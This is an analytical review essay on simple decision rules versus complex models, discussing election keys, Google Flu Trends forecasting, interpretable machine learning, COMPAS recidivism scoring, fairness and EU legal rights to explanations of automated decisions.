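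The best-known tallying rule for elections comes from the historian Allan Lichtman, who studied American presidential elections from 1860 to 1980 and drew up 13 true-or-false statements, or "keys". They are mostly about the record of the party in the White House, and cover the economy, scandals, foreign policy, the candidates' charisma and other matters. If six or more are false, the rule predicts that the challenger will win. Lichtman fixed the keys before the 1984 election, so every election since has been an out-of-population test.

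In September 2016 Lichtman counted six false keys and predicted that Donald Trump would beat Hillary Clinton. The statistician Nate Silver's model, which combined polls with demographic and economic data, gave Clinton a 71.4% chance. Katsikopoulos and Canellas present this as a success for the simple rule. But an event with a 28.6% chance should happen more than one time in four, so one such result is weak evidence against Silver's model. Counting one more key as true would also have reversed Lichtman's prediction, and some keys, such as charisma, require judgment.

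There is also a dispute about what the rule predicts. Katsikopoulos and Canellas note that, according to Lichtman, the keys predict the popular vote, which Trump lost in 2016. In 2000, Lichtman predicted that Al Gore would win, and Gore won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule with correctly predicting every election since 1984, whereas Wang and colleagues credit it with nine out of ten. The record is perfect only if the popular vote is counted as the outcome in 2000 and the presidency in 2016.

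In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost both the presidency and the popular vote. The keys have been right in nine of eleven elections on either measure. They were wrong about the president in 2000 and 2024, and about the popular vote in 2016 and 2024. That is a good record, but eleven elections, several of them landslides, are too few to establish that the keys are better than a statistical model.

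### The stable-world principle

*Classification in the Wild* explains such results with the stable-world principle, which it sometimes calls the unstable-world principle. According to this principle, complex algorithms have the advantage where conditions stay the same or change predictably, and simple rules can match or beat them where conditions change unpredictably. Its examples of stable tasks include chess, Go and face recognition, and its examples of unstable ones include policing, sports and business.

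Katsikopoulos and colleagues support their case with a classification task from business. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they treated customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. Wübben and von Wangenheim compared how well this rule and a standard statistical model of repeat purchases predicted what customers would do. They fitted the model to the first half of the data. The rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, and the model misclassified 27%. For the clothing company, the figures were 17% and 25%. The two methods tied at an online music retailer.

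The most detailed test of the principle in *Classification in the Wild* involves forecasting a quantity rather than classifying cases. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were related to flu. Its first version, trained on data from 2003 to 2007, combined 45 variables selected from 50 million search queries. Its estimates correlated at 0.97 with official figures in its first test, but it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160. In early 2013, *Nature* reported that the system was predicting more than double the official share of visits (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Google closed it in 2015 after two more revisions.

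Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that simply repeats the latest official figure:

$$p_t = o_{t-1}$$

Here *p* is the prediction for week *t*, and *o* is the official figure for the week before. The rule has no parameters to estimate. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a linear regression on the same figure, updating its two parameters every week. The test ran from March 2007 to August 2015, with errors measured in percentage points of doctor visits.

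| Method | Mean absolute error, final official figures | Mean absolute error, first-released figures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter regression | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Flu accounted for roughly 2% of visits on average, so Google's typical error was large. The first-released figures are the fairer test of the simple rule, because a forecaster would not have had health officials' later revisions. These figures leave out some weeks, mostly in summer. On them, the regression had a slightly smaller average error than the rule, although the rule was closer in the typical week.

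The study shows that recent official data were a better guide to flu levels than Google searches. It is weaker evidence for simplicity, because Google's system estimated flu from searches, whereas the simple rule and the regression started from last week's official figure. A fair test of complexity would give that figure to a complex model too. The regression did about as well as the rule even though it, like Google's system, learned from past data, a practice that Katsikopoulos and colleagues blame for Google's failure to foresee swine flu.

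### Simplicity or adaptability

The journal published four commentaries on the flu study. In one of them, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle (2021) argues that the authors confuse simplicity with adaptability. Economists call repeating the last figure a random walk forecast, and it works well when the average level of a series suddenly changes.

Suppose that flu visits vary randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*², and the mean jumps to *μ*\*. A model that keeps predicting the old mean has an expected squared error of

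$$\sigma^2 + (\mu^* - \mu)^2$$

in every later week until someone updates it. The simple rule is wrong in the week of the jump, but then starts from the new level. Its expected squared error is afterwards 2*σ*², because each prediction contains the previous week's random variation as well. The rule is therefore better after a jump larger than *σ*, and worse after a smaller one. If the mean never changes, its expected squared error is twice that of a model that knows the mean.

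The model that predicts the old mean forever is also very simple, so simplicity cannot explain why the rule stays accurate when conditions change. In the flu study, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested another simple model, which repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier. It also uses a single number and no parameters, but its mean error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's.

Castle adds that complex models can adapt too, and cites a combination of a neural network and a traditional statistical method that won the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. Using the latest figure as the forecast can also fail badly when change continues in one direction. If infections double every week, each weekly forecast is half the true number.

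In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) agree that the relation between simplicity and adaptability needs systematic study. They distinguish the adaptability of a single model from their own question, which is how to choose the right model for a situation. They also tested rules that follow the latest trend:

$$p_t = o_{t-1} + a(o_{t-1} - o_{t-2})$$

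This rule repeats the last figure when *a* = 0 and predicts that the latest change will happen again when *a* = 1. The choice of *a* made little difference for flu, with the mean error ranging only from 0.172 to 0.198 points across all values between 0 and 1. A trend rule would still fall behind a doubling epidemic, though by less than repeating the last figure would. After weeks with 100 and 200 cases, it would predict 300 with *a* = 1, when the next figure would be 400.

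Another disagreement is about overfitting. Castle argues that strict selection can control it: screening 10,000 irrelevant variables at a significance level of 0.0001 would leave only one on average. The reply points out that Google had reduced 50 million search terms to 45 and still failed. That does not refute Castle, because a model that captures a real relationship can still fail when an unexpected change ends that relationship, and Castle treats this as a separate problem from overfitting.

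Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that a result from one series of flu figures cannot support a general conclusion. They also point to "global" models, which learn from many related series. Such a model could learn how outbreaks develop in regions that flu reaches early and apply this to regions it reaches later. Because it has more data, it can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this an excellent direction for further comparisons. Ben Taieb and Taylor also recommend combining the forecasts of several models. Katsikopoulos and colleagues are more doubtful about this because they do not think it can deal with an unexpected shock.

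Moss, in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, questions whether the simple forecast is useful. Preparing for an outbreak takes longer than the rule's one-week horizon, and a government considering compulsory masks needs to predict what would happen with and without them, but the rule gives the same forecast in both cases. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that using trends might help with longer forecasts, and mention an Austrian COVID-19 rule of this kind that did better than the government's expert team. This does not address the need to compare outcomes with and without compulsory masks.

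Goodwin's (2022) *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* is closer to the original paper's position, and discusses what forecasters should show before they choose a complex method over a simple one. The reply endorses Goodwin's demand that forecasters test models on data they did not use for training, and asks for out-of-population tests as well. All four commentaries support comparing complex models with simple ones, and a reader can agree with that without accepting the stable-world principle.

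### Judging stability in advance

The principle helps people choose a method only if they can tell whether a situation is stable before they know which method did better. Otherwise, they can count any success for a simple rule as proof that conditions were unstable. Katsikopoulos and Canellas acknowledge that no complete theory yet explains when transparent rules match complex ones.

Simple rules do relatively well on small samples even when conditions are stable, so their success is not a reliable sign that conditions have changed. Bank failures are rare and also subject to changing conditions, so either small samples or changing conditions could explain the tree's performance in 2008.

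Past volatility offers some guidance on when simple rules predict better. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review by William Sherden, who found that economists forecast steady quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, while simple rules were better for volatile ones such as interest rates. But a series can vary widely in a regular way, as flu does between summer and winter, and a steady series can change without warning. The relation between searches and flu appeared stable in Google's first test, but it changed about a year later with swine flu.

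Knowing what might cause a change can help more. Attackers have a reason to change their behaviour once they know how soldiers identify them, and news reports about flu can make healthy people search for symptoms. People can foresee both risks but not when they will occur. But foreseeing them isn't enough to choose a method, because a complex model that someone updates often may adapt faster than a fixed tree.

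Forecasters can also run a simple rule alongside a complex model to see when the complex model starts to do worse. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. A weekly comparison with the latest official figure would have exposed the problem long before September 2013. Such comparisons work less well for bank failures or presidential elections, where years can pass before there are enough new cases to show that a rule has stopped working.

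## Transparency and the debate over interpretable AI

*Classification in the Wild* argues for simple rules on the grounds of transparency as well as accuracy. Its definition of a transparent model depends on the users, who must be able to grasp the model, remember it, explain it to others and work through it themselves. Katsikopoulos and colleagues regard such transparency as a right in a democracy, at least in areas such as health and justice, where people have to live with the decisions that a model influences.

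By this definition, the same model can be transparent to statisticians and opaque to patients. When Ben Taieb and Taylor described simple epidemic models as transparent, Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked to whom they were transparent. Researchers can follow the equations in such models, but many of the people affected by a lockdown cannot. Publishing a model's code is also not enough to make it transparent, because nobody can memorize a random forest with hundreds of trees.

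Like the book, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, ties clarity to the audience. It defines explainable AI as AI that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear. The book also requires that users be able to work out the model's answer themselves. Doctors can do this with the heart-attack tree, but residents could not do it with the regression on the pocket cards because they could not remember its probabilities.

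### Explaining a complex model or using a readable one

In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI. The announcement included a chart in which more accurate methods are harder to explain. If this is generally true, it makes sense to keep a complex model for its accuracy and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, an approach called post-hoc explanation.

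The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes relying on post-hoc explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

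An explanation can also match a model's output while misdescribing how the model works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions using race and "explain" that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, although the first model never used race. Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier uses, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a flute.

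Rudin also rejects the trade-off in DARPA's chart, which has no units on its axes and does not come from data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods Rudin's team tried on a fixed data set differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the method did. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that asked teams to build a black box and explain it. One team submitted a fully readable model instead. Rudin puts its accuracy at about 74%, compared with 73% for the best black box.

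These examples show that the trade-off is not universal, but it does exist on some data sets. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, for instance, random forests ranked cases noticeably better than short checklists did. The apparent size of the trade-off also depends on which methods are compared. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a method from 1984, with a 2018 deep learning model and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

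The book's authors and Rudin agree that people should try a readable model before they accept an opaque one. Rudin suggests turning this into law, either by banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or by requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models do. They differ more on how to find the rule. Rudin wants a computer to search for the best one, by minimizing

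$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

With *λ* = 0.01, the search adds another condition only if that condition reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but a program called CORELS can do it for short lists of if-then rules. Rudin argues that methods that build a rule one step at a time, such as CART, may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

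Katsikopoulos and his co-authors also use computer searches, but they add rules from psychology that people can sometimes build, as well as apply, without a computer. The evidence is mixed. The pencil-and-paper methods did worse than a computer search in tests by Phillips and colleagues, which supports Rudin. But Jung and colleagues lost very little accuracy by rounding the weights of a regression, a method that Rudin says does not tend to produce accurate models.

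### Psychological AI

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) names this approach and defines it as designing algorithms from what psychologists know about how people think. In line with the stable-world principle, Gigerenzer recommends it for ill-defined or changeable problems, and notes that the biggest successes of AI, from the chess computer Deep Blue to GPT-4, owe little to psychology.

Gigerenzer's two main examples are rounding and the flu rule that repeats last week's figure. People who read a news article with rounded numbers later recall the quantities more accurately than people who read the exact ones, so a rule with rounded weights should be easier to remember. Gigerenzer illustrates this with a coarser version of the bail checklist by Jung and colleagues. Defendants get 3 points if they are 18 to 20, 2 if they are 21 to 30, and 1 if they are 31 to 50. One missed court date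 adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. Anyone with at least 4 points has to post bail.

Anyone could learn this rule in a minute, but the extra rounding changes some bail decisions. A 40-year-old with two missed court dates has 4 points and must post bail, whereas the finer version of the checklist releases the same defendant. It is also debatable how much psychology the rule contains. A standard statistical procedure selected the two cues and estimated their weights, and psychology provided a reason for rounding them. Statisticians and decision researchers were already studying equal weights in the 1970s because such weights predict well, whether or not they are easy to remember.

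### COMPAS and the short recidivism rules

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. It draws on a questionnaire with 137 questions and produces a score from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the calculation secret.

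Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin. He denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him high-risk. The court considered the score among other factors and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not examine or contest the calculation. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that courts may use COMPAS "if used properly", required a written warning on future reports, and added that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

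Katsikopoulos and Canellas object that the court never explained what proper use is. They also ask what the score contributed if the sentence would have been the same without it. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

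Much simpler rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organization ProPublica had collected. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, they found that COMPAS classified 65.4% of defendants correctly, and a regression with seven cues classified 66.6% correctly. A regression with only age and the number of previous convictions was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS.

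Rudin prints a rule list that CORELS found in the same data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is almost a fast-and-frugal tree, except that the first two steps each combine two cues. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), by Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, reports that rule lists from CORELS classified 66.5% of held-back cases correctly, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

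The owner of COMPAS, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the comparison is misleading because most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company's documentation supports this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the general score depends on 26 questionnaire items and two ages. The fair comparison is therefore between two cues and 28, which still favours the short rule.

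The correction also weakens one of Rudin's arguments. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. The chance is about 25% with 28 entries and 2% with two.

Dressel and Farid also found that online volunteers without legal training were nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues reply in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the volunteers had advantages judges lack. The volunteers saw only a few relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every answer whether they were right, while judges get long files full of irrelevant details and rarely find out what happened later.

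*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested this objection with 645 participants. Under conditions close to the original ones, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. On violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants who received feedback and 60% for those who did not. But predicting that nobody will be rearrested would also be right 89% of the time, so the ability to rank defendants by risk is more informative than accuracy.

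Lin and colleagues used records from a southwestern state to compare how people and algorithms ranked individuals by their risk of returning to prison. Participants were given ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half they judged riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for a new regression.

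These findings are evidence against unaided judgment but not against short rules, which are algorithms too. However, the regression also ranked people better when it had the ten extra facts, so age and criminal record are not always enough. It is unclear how much of this gain a short rule could achieve by adding one or two of the extra facts. Holsinger and colleagues also note that probation officers use risk tools to decide what treatment or training a person needs, and that age and past convictions don't help with this decision because nobody can change them.

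Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off in the Broward County data only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. This makes the accuracy figures unreliable, but all the methods were tested on the same data, so they may still perform about equally well once the data are corrected. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticize researchers more generally for using these records as a benchmark without considering how criminal justice works.

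COMPAS is also a poor example of the dangers of complex machine learning. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The case does illustrate the harm secrecy can do. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history, using a regression that assumed a straight-line effect of age. Rudin and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at the lowest score at each age. According to the documentation, a criminal record or a drug problem can only raise the score, so the lowest scores should belong to people with neither and reflect age alone. These scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50, so they did not form a straight line. The apparent effect of race could therefore be an effect of age, but only the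 company can settle the question.

### Whether people use clear models better

People who understand a model do not necessarily use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants across their experiments estimate apartment prices with the help of a regression that used either two or eight cues. Participants saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-cue model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

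People might catch more errors in a fast-and-frugal tree than in a printed regression, because the tree is easier to use, but this needs testing. The experiments do show that people can understand and apply a model, which is most of what the book's definition of transparency requires, without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

There is some evidence that opacity itself causes errors. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite research on forecasters who adjust a model's output for something the model has already taken into account, and so count it twice. Judges using COMPAS can make the opposite mistake and overlook the seriousness of the current crime, which the model does not include. They are supposed to add this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. The four-line CORELS rule also leaves it out, but anyone reading the rule can see that.

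### Simplicity and fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple rules have a hidden drawback because they treat people the same even when they differ in ways that matter. In their mathematical model, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group.

For example, suppose a lender looks only at income and approves groups in which at least 70% of people repay. Of 100 low-income applicants, 60% would repay, so the lender rejects them all. But 20 of them have always paid their rent on time, and 90% of those 20 would repay. If the lender also considered rent records, it could approve these 20 and make more good loans. If most low-income applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, many of the newly approved borrowers probably will too.

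Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. Suppose that 70 of the 100 low-income applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, but only 12 of the 20 with good rent records do. The group's average repayment rate is then about 59%, and the others' is about 63%. A lender who ignores rent records can therefore predict better by using group membership, which wouldn't be necessary if the lender considered the records.

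This is a serious objection to rules with two or three cues, but the proof assumes that the true success rates are known. With little data, the lender would have to estimate the repayment rate of people with good rent records from a handful of cases. The theorem also shows only that a better complex rule exists, which doesn't mean that the complex model a court or bank buys is better.

In the recidivism data, more complex models did not treat black and white defendants more equally. Angelino and colleagues found that both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A short rule therefore does not remove such gaps, but Rudin and colleagues argue that it makes them easier to debate, because defendants and the public can see which cues produce them.

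### Legal rights to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin objected in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin. Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

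The ruling is close to the book's view that disclosure is not the same as transparency, but it does not require a readable model. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, even if another change would have been easier for that person. With a short rule, the applicant can see every change that would reverse the decision.

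The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems in areas such as employment and credit. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organization that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this right, which does not require the model to be readable.

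### How far the argument reaches

Katsikopoulos and Canellas do not dispute the success of deep learning with images, video and speech. Fast-and-frugal trees and tallies need cues that someone has already defined, and a few questions about individual pixels cannot identify a face. These rules also choose from a fixed set of categories, so they cannot replace a language model that writes text or computer code.

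Language models can, however, help people make simple rules. In *"Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree"*, Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues (2025) had language models write decision trees from general knowledge, without training data. On some small data sets, these trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data. People can read and test such a tree even if they cannot tell how the language model arrived at it.

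Feng and colleagues, in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use a language model to propose cues and extract their values from text or images, then combine the cues in a transparent model. This allows readable rules to be applied to material they otherwise could not be, but only the last step is transparent. If a language model reads a patient's notes and reports that chest pain is not the chief complaint, a doctor can easily follow the rest of the heart-attack tree but still not know why the language model gave that answer.

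Researchers also continue to use fast-and-frugal trees without language models. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, use them to decide which patients should receive a treatment with serious side effects. They fit a tree to one part of the data and use the rest to check that, with high probability, the share of treated patients who do not benefit stays below a chosen limit.

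In the introductory example, 80% of untreated patients have a bad outcome at any age, while the rate for treated patients rises steadily from zero at age 30 to 50% at age 80. If patients are spread evenly over these ages, treating everyone leaves 25% with a bad outcome. To keep the share of treated patients who do not benefit to 10%, doctors could treat only those up to 50, but then 52% of all patients would have a bad outcome. A decision tree that asks only whether the patient is over 50 makes this policy easy to follow. It also lets a 51-year-old patient see why the doctor withheld treatment and argue that the limit is too strict.
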